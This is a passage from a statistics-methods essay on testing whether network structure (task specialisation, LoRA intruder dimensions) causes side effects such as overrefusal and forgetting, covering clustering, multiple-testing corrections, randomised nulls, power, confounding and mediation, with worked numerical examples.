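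The ordinary pooled regression also blends the between-group and within-group slopes. *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020) gives the pooled slope as a weighted average of the two, with the predictor's ICC as the weight on the between-group slope. If the ICC of specialisation is 0.9, the comparison between settings gets 90% of the weight and the comparison between seeds gets 10%.

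Mixed-effects models give too many false positives when there are few groups. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reports simulations in which uncorrected models had a false positive rate of about 8.5% with six groups and 5.5% with 70, instead of the intended 5%. Adjusting the degrees of freedom can correct for this. Cameron and Miller put the threshold for "few" between 20 and 50 groups, depending on the data, and the estimated 38 four-layer settings fall in that range.

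The model can also include other sources of randomness. *Memory or a Clock?*, a 2026 comparison of two agent architectures, trains both on the same 30 seeds and separately estimates how much scores vary with the training seed, the map and repeated evaluation of the same weights. If a sweep reuses the same ten seeds in every setting, its model could similarly include an effect for each seed, since some seeds might do well in all settings.

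### Testing many correlations at once

None of these procedures helps if the researcher tries many correlations and reports the best one. Suppose a study of two-layer networks measures the specialisation of four components with three techniques, then correlates each measurement with two versions of overrefusal, both with and without an accuracy filter. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 correlations. If there were no real relationships, about 2.4 of them would have p < 0.05 on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 91%. The tests overlap heavily, so the chance would be lower, but still far above 5%.

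The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 48 ≈ 0.001. It limits the chance of any false positive, whether or not the tests are independent, but it can miss real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th of M with 0.05 × k / M, and declares significant every result up to the last one below its threshold.

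For example, suppose the eight components of a four-layer network have these invented p-values: 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.041, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Without correction, five are below 0.05. With the Bonferroni correction, only the first is significant, because the threshold is 0.006. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the first three are significant, because their thresholds are 0.006, 0.013 and 0.019, but the fourth is not, because its threshold is 0.025.

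A permutation test can account for the overlap between tests. The researcher shuffles whole rows of overrefusal scores within settings, recomputes all 48 correlations and records the strongest. After several thousand shuffles, the researcher compares the real correlations with the recorded ones. With this method, two techniques that give almost the same specialisation scores count as little more than one test.

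All these corrections assume p-values or shuffles that already account for the dependence between runs. A four-layer p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 48 tests, but a p-value of 0.14 is not significant even without correction.

The copying study avoided much of the problem by adding up specialisation over all components and reporting one correlation per depth. A reader cannot tell whether its researchers tried other scores first. Trying several scores is legitimate while developing a measure, but the p-value for the score with the strongest correlation is then too small, even if choosing that score seemed obvious afterwards. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar point about automated searches for circuits, where researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go. It proposes intervals that stay valid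 however often the researcher looks at the data.

A simpler solution is to keep some data out of the search. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether language models' explanations of their answers draw on what caused those answers. He used one set of questions to develop each measure and a second to settle the remaining choices, then analysed a third set once, after everything was fixed. In a sweep, one could similarly choose the measure, filter and type of correlation on half of the settings, then run one test on the other half. Splitting individual runs would not be enough, because runs from the same setting with different seeds would end up in both halves.

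The seeds can also be fixed in advance. *Memory or a Clock?* used a plan file, written before training, that named three pilot seeds and gave a rule for generating the other 27. This prevents anyone from adding seeds until a result becomes significant or quietly replacing seeds that spoil it.

### Comparing with randomised networks

A correlation can be too strong to be chance and still come from the measuring procedure rather than anything the networks learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for this and applies it to methods that study one model at a time. The researcher runs the whole analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism, such as copies with random weights, and checks whether the real network's result stands out from theirs.

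Suppose the analysis gives a score T for the real network, and B randomised networks give B further scores. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

Adding the ones counts the real network among the possible outcomes and keeps the false positive rate at or below its intended level for any B. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100.

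Comparing a model with copies that have random weights can give very different results from comparing it with random guessing. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another experiment, classifiers predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

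In the third, the task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the first layer) already accounted for about 45% of the variance. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end were clearly better than the randomised ones. Comparing the trained layers with guessing would have credited them with information already in the input.

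Applying this to the copying study requires a null for the whole set of runs. The most direct one replaces every pretrained model with an untrained one of the same size, computes total specialisation with the same code, and correlates it with the real model's overrefusal. Doing this 100 times gives 100 null correlations. This null is too easy to beat, because an untrained network answers at most about one question in fifty correctly, with or without any given block. Its specialisation score would be close to zero in every run, and the null correlations would probably be close to zero too.

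A harder null keeps the trained networks but removes the meaning of the two tasks:

1. Divide the test sequences at random into two groups, each with equal numbers of copy-first and copy-last sequences.
2. Compute total specialisation as if these groups were the two tasks.
3. Correlate this meaningless score with peak overrefusal across the runs.
4. Repeat with 100 random divisions and compare the real correlation with the 100 others.

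Any correlation that survives in step 3 comes from the noise floor of the specialisation score. This floor is highest in models that guess between the first and last symbols after an ablation. In the copying study, those are mostly balanced models, which also overrefuse more, so the meaningless score would probably correlate positively with overrefusal. If so, the noise floor cannot explain the study's negative correlation and makes it look weaker than it is.

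Eftekharizadeh found that this kind of null can catch errors that a random one misses. In one model, he identified a direction in the activations that encoded a misleading hint about the answer, and measured how much intervening on it affected the model's explanation. The effect was clearly larger than for a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction found by the same procedure with the hint labels scrambled produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect was unrelated to which hint the model had seen.

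The researcher could also measure specialisation at an early checkpoint, before the model can tell the two rules apart, and correlate it with overrefusal after fine-tuning. If this correlation were as strong as the one from the fully trained network, that would suggest that the hyperparameters, or something else present early on, predict overrefusal without the finished circuits. An imbalanced curriculum may cause some separation early, so the checkpoint would have to come from very early in training.

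None of these tests requires retraining, and ablating a few blocks takes only a few passes over the test sequences. They can rule out an explanation based on the measuring procedure, but settings-level tests are still needed because the randomised scores come from the same dependent runs.

### How many runs to train

A study should be large enough to detect the correlation it is looking for. The number of independent runs needed for an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 is approximately

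n = 3 + (2.80 / z)²

where z is the transformed correlation used for the confidence intervals, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% threshold) and 0.84 (for 80% power). For r = 0.21, z = 0.213 and n is about 175. For r = 0.70, about 14 runs would be enough.

Clustering multiplies that number. The table assumes ICCs of 0.9 and 0.8 again and a true correlation of 0.21.

| Seeds per setting | Inflation factor | Runs needed | Settings needed |
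|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 175 | 175 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 301 | 151 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 427 | 142 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 679 | 136 |
| 10 | 7.48 | 1,309 | 131 |

Extra seeds barely reduce the number of settings needed to detect a pooled correlation, so it is much more efficient to train many settings with one or two seeds each. Testing the within-setting correlation, however, requires several seeds per setting, and each setting uses up one run to estimate its average. The four-layer sweep's estimated 385 runs in 38 settings leave about 347 for that test, which would have a power of about 98% if the within-setting correlation were really 0.21. The existing runs may therefore be too few to establish the pooled correlation but enough to test for one within settings, although measurement noise would probably weaken the correlation they show.

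The same arithmetic helps to interpret a non-significant result. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, notes that calculating a finished study's power from the correlation it observed adds nothing to the p-value, and instead reports the smallest true effect that the design would detect 80% of the time. For the four-layer networks, that effect is a correlation of about 0.14 if all 385 runs are independent and about 0.38 if they are equivalent to 51 independent runs. In the second case, a non-significant result would be compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderately strong one.

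## Separating structure from causes it shares with the side effect

A correlation that survives every test for chance can still come entirely from a shared cause. In the copying study, the obvious candidate is the curriculum, which shifted both specialisation and overrefusal. The two could therefore correlate strongly across all the runs even if they were unrelated within each curriculum.

### A correlation of −0.70 with no effect behind it

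The numbers here are invented. Half of the runs use a balanced curriculum and half an imbalanced one, and within each group the two scores are unrelated.

| | Balanced | Imbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean specialisation | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean overrefusal | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of each score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correlation between the scores | 0 | 0 |

The pooled correlation takes four steps:

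1. With two equal groups and no relationship inside either, the covariance is a quarter of the product of the gaps between the means: ¼ × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.10.
2. The variance of specialisation is the variance within groups, 0.2² = 0.04, plus a quarter of the squared gap, ¼ × 0.8² = 0.16. The total is 0.20.
3. The variance of overrefusal is 0.04 + ¼ × 0.5² = 0.1025.
4. The correlation is −0.10 / √(0.20 × 0.1025) ≈ −0.70.

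The numbers were chosen so that this equals the study's two-layer figure. The study's scatter plots include two imbalanced curricula, one starting with each task. If two thirds of the invented runs were imbalanced, the correlation would still be −0.67.

A line fitted to all the invented runs has a slope of −0.5. A developer who trusted it would expect raising a balanced model's specialisation by 0.4 to cut its overrefusal by 20 percentage points. In this example, the increase wouldn't change overrefusal, because only the curriculum affects it.

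Bruijns and colleagues have evidence against this reading. Their specialised balanced runs overrefused less than their other balanced runs, whereas in the invented data the two would overrefuse equally. But the specialised runs appeared at particular hyperparameter values, and a learning rate that encourages specialisation may also make refusal training spread less. The experiments on forgetting show how easily the learning rate can be a common cause.

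A correlation among runs that share only a curriculum would have the same weakness. Only a correlation among runs with the same setting holds both the curriculum and the hyperparameters constant. Bruijns and colleagues report neither correlation, but computing both from the existing sweep would require no new training.

### A linear model of curriculum, structure and side effect

Two equations make the problem precise. Let X be the curriculum (0 for balanced, 1 for imbalanced), S specialisation and Y overrefusal. Leaving out constants,

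S = aX + u

Y = cX + bS + v

The coefficient a is the curriculum's effect on specialisation. The study is meant to estimate b, the effect of specialisation on overrefusal. The coefficient c is the curriculum's effect on overrefusal by any other route. Everything else that varies between runs, such as the random seed, goes into u and v.

The pooled slope of Y on S estimates

b + c × a × Var(X) / Var(S)

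provided u and v are unrelated to each other and to the curriculum. The second term is the contribution of the common cause. It vanishes if the curriculum has no other route to overrefusal (c = 0) or no effect on specialisation (a = 0). In the invented data, a = 0.8, b = 0 and c = −0.5, and Var(X) is 0.25 because the groups are equal. The second term is therefore −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.20 = −0.5, which is the entire pooled slope.

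Subtracting each group's average from its runs removes X from both equations, since X is the same for every run in a group. What remains is

S − average S = u − average u

Y − average Y = b × (S − average S) + (v − average v)

The slope of the line fitted to these remainders is b, again provided that u and v are unrelated. The table uses the same means and standard deviations as the first example but changes how much of the curriculum's effect on overrefusal passes through specialisation.

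| Share of the effect passing through specialisation | b | c | Pooled correlation | Within-group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Half | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| All | −0.63 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.63 |

The pooled correlation is strong in every row, so it is little help in telling which row is true. The within-group correlation ranges from zero to moderately strong.

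The rows also predict different results for unusual runs. Suppose a balanced run and an imbalanced run both have a specialisation of 0.6. If none of the effect passes through specialisation, their expected overrefusal is 60% and 10% respectively. If all of it does, both should overrefuse about 35% of the time. Specialised balanced runs are therefore very valuable, but they are scarce in the example because 0.6 is two standard deviations above the balanced average, and only about 2% of normally distributed scores are that high.

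With real sweeps, the averages to subtract are those of each setting, which removes the effects of every hyperparameter as well as the curriculum. Three problems can still keep the within-setting slope from recovering b.

Differences between seeds may also have common causes. Suppose b is really 0, but some seeds produce models that are slightly more specialised and slightly less prone to overrefuse, for an unrelated reason. If u and v have a correlation of −0.25 in the first row of the table, the within-group slope is −0.25 instead of 0.

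Measurement error in the specialisation score has the opposite effect. It multiplies the slope by the score's reliability among runs of the same setting. If half of the score's variance among those runs is error, a true slope of −0.63 would be estimated at about −0.31. Random error in the overrefusal score makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it.

Specialisation and overrefusal may also vary too little within a setting to show whether they are related. At the study's main hyperparameters, the balanced models that had learned the rules gave almost identical patching results, so their specialisation presumably varied little. The imbalanced models' circuits varied a lot, but those models hardly overrefused, so any effect of structure on overrefusal would be hard to detect. A weak correlation within those settings would therefore be poor evidence that specialisation is irrelevant. A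 better test would use settings where both scores vary between seeds, such as hyperparameter values at which only some balanced seeds specialise.

### Dividing the curriculum's effect into two routes

Mediation analysis is the standard method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. With the linear model it takes three steps:

1. Regress S on X to estimate a.
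2. Regress Y on X and S together to estimate c and b.
3. Report a × b as the indirect effect, which passes through specialisation, and c as the direct effect, which covers everything else.

The two add up to the total effect, c + ab, which is the difference in average overrefusal between the curricula. It is −0.5 in every row of the table.

The total effect has a causal interpretation because the researchers assigned the curriculum. Nothing about a run could influence which curriculum it received, so a difference between the group averages, beyond what chance would produce, is the curriculum's doing. (This holds only if the comparison includes every assigned run, and the 90% accuracy filter breaks it.)

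Specialisation lacks this protection because it was not assigned. Each run developed its own degree of specialisation for reasons that may also affect overrefusal, and the regression in step 2 cannot separate the influence of those reasons from an effect of specialisation. In the example with a seed-level common cause of specialisation and overrefusal, step 2 estimates b as −0.25, although the true value is 0. The estimated indirect effect is then 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.20, and the researcher reports that specialisation mediates 40% of the curriculum's effect when it mediates none.

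Measurement error biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If specialisation carries the whole effect but half of its within-group variance is error, the analysis attributes only half of the effect to specialisation and the rest to the direct route. When both problems are present, the estimate can be too high or too low.

Reverse causation, at least, is not a concern, because Bruijns and colleagues measured specialisation before refusal training began.

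### Why the curriculum is a doubtful instrument

An instrumental variable makes it possible to estimate b without assuming that u and v are unrelated. The variable must change S, share no causes with Y, and affect Y only through S. If the curriculum met these conditions, c would be 0, and dividing its effect on overrefusal by its effect on specialisation would give b. In the invented data, that ratio is −0.5 / 0.8 ≈ −0.63 in all three rows of the table, but it equals b only in the row where the whole effect passes through specialisation. Using the curriculum as an instrument therefore assumes that c is 0, which is what the study is meant to test.

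The copying study gives reasons to doubt that assumption. Besides specialisation, the curriculum changes whether a model learns the rules at all, whether it learns the two tasks together or one after the other, and how separately its residual stream represents the two tasks.

One could reasonably treat separate representations as another sign of the separate circuits and count them as part of S. The claim would then be about a broad notion of separation, which total specialisation only partly measures. A developer who raised the specialisation score without separating the representations might get no benefit.

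The sweep allows a partial check because it varied how lopsided the imbalanced curriculum was at the start, and each starting mixture gives its own ratio relative to the balanced curriculum. If specialisation were the only route to overrefusal, these ratios should agree within sampling error. Disagreement would show that the assumption fails, but agreement would be weaker evidence that it holds, because every lopsided mixture probably shares the same other routes.

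### The same problem in research on generalisation

Researchers who study why neural networks perform well on new data ran into this difficulty in much larger sweeps. They had many measures of a trained network, such as the size of its weights, that were supposed to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and on its training data. A typical paper tested one measure on a few networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on the same large population of networks.

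They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and trained a network with every combination. That made 3⁷ = 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With five repetitions and a second dataset of house numbers, the total exceeded 10,000. They stopped each network at about the same training loss and discarded those that never reached it, because otherwise the loss could predict the gap.

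They worried that a hyperparameter could affect both the measure and the gap, as the curriculum may affect both specialisation and overrefusal, and proposed two ways to deal with this.

The simpler one builds on Kendall's correlation, τ, which compares runs two at a time. A pair counts +1 if the run with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. The average over all pairs is τ. The granulated coefficient, Ψ, restricts which pairs count:

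1. Pick one hyperparameter, and group together the runs that agree on all the others.
2. Compute τ within each group and average over the groups.
3. Repeat for every hyperparameter and average the results.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imaginary measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly and is random among networks of equal depth. It would reach an overall τ of 0.362 in their population but a Ψ of only 0.11, because it is useless for six of the seven hyperparameters.

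The averages for single hyperparameters are often more informative than Ψ. The Fisher–Rao metric, for example, had an overall τ of only 0.078. It ordered networks correctly more often than not for six of the hyperparameters, but its coefficient for depth was −0.553. The best measures were based on sharpness, which is how quickly the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. One that scaled the movement to the size of each weight reached a Ψ of 0.516.

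### The granulated coefficient on a small sweep

In this invented sweep, two curricula and two learning rates make four settings, with three seeds each.

| Curriculum | Learning rate | Specialisation (three seeds) | Overrefusal, % (same seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Low | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 58, 64, 61 |
| Balanced | High | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 47, 41, 44 |
| Imbalanced | Low | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 18, 24, 21 |
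| Imbalanced | High | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 9, 3, 6 |

The twelve runs form 66 pairs. The more specialised run overrefuses less in all 54 pairs that cross settings. In the 12 pairs that share a setting, it overrefuses less in six and more in six. These cancel, so the overall τ is −54/66 = −0.82.

The granulated coefficient compares curricula using only pairs with the same learning rate. Specialisation and overrefusal differ in opposite directions in every such pair, so the coefficient for the curriculum is −1. The coefficient for the learning rate, which uses only pairs with the same curriculum, is also −1. Their average is Ψ = −1, which is stronger than the overall correlation even though specialisation and overrefusal are unrelated among runs that differ only in seed.

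If we swap the overrefusal figures of the two learning rates within each curriculum, the high learning rate goes with both more specialisation and more overrefusal. The curriculum coefficient stays at −1, but the learning rate coefficient becomes +1, so Ψ is 0. The overall τ is still −0.27.

In the swapped version, the granulated coefficient shows that the measure only follows the curriculum. In the original, the coefficient is perfect even though the relationship may come entirely from common causes, because holding the other hyperparameters constant doesn't stop the one that varies from affecting both scores. If every hyperparameter moves both scores in a consistent direction, Ψ will be strong whether or not specialisation matters. Jiang and colleagues call the coefficient only a small step towards capturing causal relationships.

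The remedy for a sweep with several seeds is to treat the seed as one more thing that can vary. Its coefficient uses only pairs from the same setting, and here it is 0. This is a within-setting correlation calculated from ranks, and it should be reported separately, because averaging it with the others would hide it. (Including it in the original version would give −0.67.)

The copying study's sweep could also supply these coefficients, but because it did not cover a full grid, each hyperparameter would have only one group per curriculum at each depth.

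### Conditioning on the hyperparameters

The other proposal by Jiang and colleagues tries to distinguish a mediator from a by-product directly. If the measure is a mediator, the hyperparameter changes the measure, which then changes the gap. If it is only a by-product, the hyperparameter changes both and the measure has no effect of its own, so the measure should carry no information about the gap once the hyperparameters are known.

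They test this with conditional mutual information:

1. Take pairs of networks and record whether the measure went up or down from one to the other, and whether the gap did.
2. Calculate how much knowing one direction reduces uncertainty about the other. This is their mutual information, which is 0 if the directions are unrelated.
3. Do this separately for each combination of values of some chosen hyperparameters, average the results, and divide by the uncertainty about the gap's direction, so that the score runs from 0 to 1.
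4. Repeat for every choice of up to two hyperparameters and keep the lowest score.

The sharpness measure with the best Ψ scored 0.054. Random numbers scored 0.0001, and the true gap with added noise (standard deviation 0.05) scored 0.050. A measure based on the largest stretching factor of each layer scored about 0.22 after conditioning on batch size but only 0.08 after conditioning on depth, so most of its predictive power came from its correlation with depth.

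The test assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only by changing some measurable property of the network. The curriculum is a doubtful instrument because it relies on a similar assumption, but the test's assumption is easier to accept because it allows any measurable property, not only total specialisation.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to step 4. If three or more hyperparameters are common causes, conditioning on two leaves at least one free to create a correlation. Conditioning on all seven would solve this, but the score would then be zero for every measure, which would suggest that no measure has any effect.

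The collapse happens because a grid with one network per setting has no pairs left to compare once every hyperparameter is fixed. If a sweep has several seeds per setting, conditioning on every hyperparameter still leaves pairs of seeds to compare within each setting, so the score can be nonzero.

Using few seeds also inflates the score. Mutual information ignores direction and is never negative, so chance patterns in different settings add up instead of cancelling. In each setting of the invented sweep, two of the three pairs of seeds happen to go one way and the third goes the other. Conditioning on both the curriculum and the learning rate would then give a score of 0.08, higher than the best score from a real measure, even though the data has no relationship among seeds. Ten seeds would reduce this bias, and shuffling the overrefusal scores within settings would show how much of it remains.

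### Looking for the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues also objected to averaging. They think a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, so they looked for the comparison in which each measure did worst.

They trained 1,000 settings with ten seeds each, varying the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and amount of training data, and evaluated 24 measures. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, and call each pair an environment. With ten seeds per setting, each environment gives 100 pairs of runs. The sign-error is the share of those pairs in which the measure predicts the wrong direction of change in the gap, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average sign-error is (1 − Ψ) / 2, so a Ψ of 0.516 means errors in about 24% of comparisons.

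Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one environment. Most measures handled changes in the amount of training data well, but many failed on changes in depth in most environments. The house-number dataset was the only one on which some measures predicted every change in depth correctly.

In the original version of the invented sweep, the prediction that more specialisation means less overrefusal has a sign-error of 0 in all four environments. After the swap, the prediction is right in both comparisons of curricula and wrong in both comparisons of learning rates, so its average sign-error is 0.5 and its worst case is 1.

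Noise can flip the direction of a small difference between runs. Dziugaite and colleagues dropped pairs whose differences were too small to order reliably, then dropped environments with too few pairs left. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width remained. Applied to the copying study, their rule would keep a pair of runs only if the two overrefusal rates, each measured on 250 sequences, differed by more than about 12 percentage points. This would remove many comparisons among imbalanced runs, which rarely overrefuse. With 10,000 sequences, a difference of two points would be enough.

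A measure that fails in the worst case can't be the whole explanation over that range of settings, but passing is weaker evidence that the measure is the explanation. Dziugaite and colleagues say that they do not seek to identify causal relationships, and they use a simple classifier to show how a measure can predict error without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its weights are longer when the classes lie close together. A guarantee based on the length of the weights can therefore match the classifier's error. But the length results from the data and the training procedure, and the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, so shrinking or stretching them after training leaves the error unchanged.

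Total specialisation could predict overrefusal across every curriculum and learning rate in a sweep, even if a researcher could raise or lower it without changing overrefusal.

### How recent work uses these methods

Recent researchers still use the tools from both of these papers but expect less from them. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) used the granulated coefficient and sign-errors together to study which measures predict how much accuracy image classifiers lose on corrupted photographs. They treated the coefficient as a screening step because an average can hide failures in particular comparisons.

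Nakai and colleagues found that measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy had an average coefficient of 0.355 in one architecture, but 0.044 and 0.092 in the other two. In the first architecture, many measures were close to chance or worse when only the learning rate changed, but a broad set of them did much better when only weight decay changed. The researchers conclude that neither correlations nor sign-errors reveal causal mechanisms.

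Zhang and Louis (2025) make a different criticism in *Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They point out that earlier comparisons often checked only whether a measure and the gap moved in the same direction, not how far the measure moved. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on increasing amounts of data and recorded its path norm, a measure of the combined size of the weights along every route from input to output. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the path norm had positive coefficients for all seven hyperparameters.

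With one optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the data grew. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, the norm was near 0.1 and did not move steadily in one direction. When that learning rate was cut to a tenth, the norm started between 100,000 and a million again and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely differed between the three versions.

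Zhang and Louis turn this into a score. They take runs with nearly identical test error, measure how much the candidate measure varies among them, and subtract the variation that comes from the random seed. The remainder is the variation that hyperparameters cause in the measure without a matching change in performance. An equivalent refusal study would compare runs with nearly the same overrefusal. If specialisation varied much more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds, the hyperparameters would be changing it for reasons unrelated to the side effect.

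A low score on this test is not enough to recommend a measure. The number of weights in a network is almost perfectly stable by this standard, because it does not depend on training. Zhang and Louis also want a measure to respond when the data become harder, and several stable measures did not.

All of these methods analyse runs that already exist. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, used a similar framework to test a new measure, the smallest fraction of its weights a network can keep without its training loss rising noticeably. They also required that optimising a measure directly during training should improve generalisation, which correlations alone cannot show. Jiang and colleagues had considered this test but decided not to rely on it. Adding the measure to the training objective may make the network harder to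 train, so a failed test would be weak evidence against the measure. Ordinary training may also already keep the measure low, in which case reducing it further would change nothing, even if the measure mattered.

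## Changing the structure of a finished model: LoRA and forgetting

A researcher can also change a finished model's structure and measure the side effect again. The edited and unedited models have the same pretraining, fine-tuning data, learning rate and seed, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Researchers studying forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning, first found a correlation across fine-tuned models and then tested it with such edits.

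### Fine-tuning with a small update

The research concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small update to them. For each weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (m × r) and A (r × n). The fine-tuned model then uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Two hyperparameters control the update: the rank, r, limits how many independent directions it can affect, and α scales it. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many.

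*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on LLaMA2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, a rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.224 on a coding test and a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.263. The LoRA model forgot less, averaging 0.617 on tests of common sense and school science, compared with 0.545 for the fully fine-tuned model.

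### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, later published at NeurIPS 2025, looked for differences in the weights themselves. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along u. The directions u and v are called singular vectors, and the strengths σ are called singular values, which are sorted from largest to smallest. The leading singular vectors are the u and v of the strongest pieces.

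Full fine-tuning left the leading singular vectors almost as they were. LoRA introduced new ones near the top of the list that resembled none of the originals, which Shuttleworth and colleagues named intruder dimensions. They count them as follows:

1. Decompose the original matrix and the fine-tuned one.
2. Take the k leading output vectors (the u's) of the fine-tuned matrix, for example k = 10.
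3. For each one, find its largest cosine similarity with any of the original matrix's output vectors, ignoring the sign.
4. Count it as an intruder if that largest similarity is below a threshold ε, for example 0.5.
5. Add up the counts over all the weight matrices in the model.

Suppose five leading vectors have largest similarities of 0.99, 0.12, 0.97, 0.43 and 0.95 (invented numbers). Two are intruders at ε = 0.5, but only one is at ε = 0.3. Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders over a range of thresholds. Low-rank LoRA models had intruders at every threshold, while fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten leading vectors.

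A vector can have low similarity to every original vector even though the originals together span the whole output space. For example, a vector that leans equally towards 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 with each. Low similarity to each original vector therefore doesn't mean the new direction lies outside the space the original matrix uses. *VeFA* (2025) criticises the definition because the similarity can also fall under permutations that lose no knowledge, and it proposes one based on whole subspaces instead.

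### The correlation, and how many runs it rests on

For the first correlation, Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using LoRA at rank 8 and several learning rates. After each epoch they counted intruders and measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining data. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971. Across LLaMA2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had fine-tuned on mathematics and code, it was 0.59 (p = 0.0006).

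Neither set of models showed a significant correlation between intruders and accuracy on the new task. The calculation that recovers a sample size from r and p gives the number of points behind each result:

| Models | Correlation with test accuracy | Reported p | Implied number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | −0.338 | 0.218 | 15 |
| LLaMA2-7B | −0.318 | 0.087 | 30 |

The 15 RoBERTa points probably come from three training runs, one per learning rate, each measured after each of five epochs. Intruders and forgetting both tended to increase during each run. The number of training steps and the distance the weights had moved would also increase, so they too would correlate strongly with forgetting within a run. If each run counted as a single point, there would be only six possible orderings, and even a perfect rank correlation would have a two-sided p-value of 0.33.

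The 30 LLaMA2-7B points are more independent, because Biderman and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of two datasets, three ranks and five durations (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs). But each combination has only one run, and the dataset, rank and duration can each change both quantities. Training more seeds to get a correlation within each setting might not have helped, because intruder counts hardly changed across five seeds when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa.

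They conclude from the non-significant results that intruders are not necessary for performance. But with 30 points, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.32 runs from about −0.61 to +0.05, so the data are also compatible with intruders being associated with clearly worse accuracy.

The learning rate is an obvious common cause of intruders and forgetting, since higher rates produced more of both. The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Fully fine-tuned models have almost no intruders but usually forget more than LoRA models, so adding enough of them would weaken the correlation and could even reverse it.

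### Turning an intruder down

To find out whether the intruders contribute to forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix that had one and rescaled it by a factor λ:

W′ = W + (λ − 1) × σuvᵀ

Here W is the fine-tuned matrix, and σ, u and v belong to the intruder. Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, λ = 0 removes the intruder, and values above 1 strengthen it. The table gives the percentage change in test accuracy and in forgetting for some of the models.

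| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics (MetaMath) | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics (MetaMath) | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code (Magicoder) | 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −4.3 | −12.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
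| RoBERTa-base, sentence entailment | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |

The first row shows the most quoted result, a third less forgetting with a 0.1% loss of accuracy. The rank-16 mathematics model lost 15% of its accuracy under the same edit, so intruders can account for much of what a model has learned as well as much of the damage. With a milder edit, where λ was between 0.7 and 0.9, the reduction in forgetting was worth the lost accuracy in almost every case. Strengthening the intruders in RoBERTa increased forgetting, as expected if they cause it.

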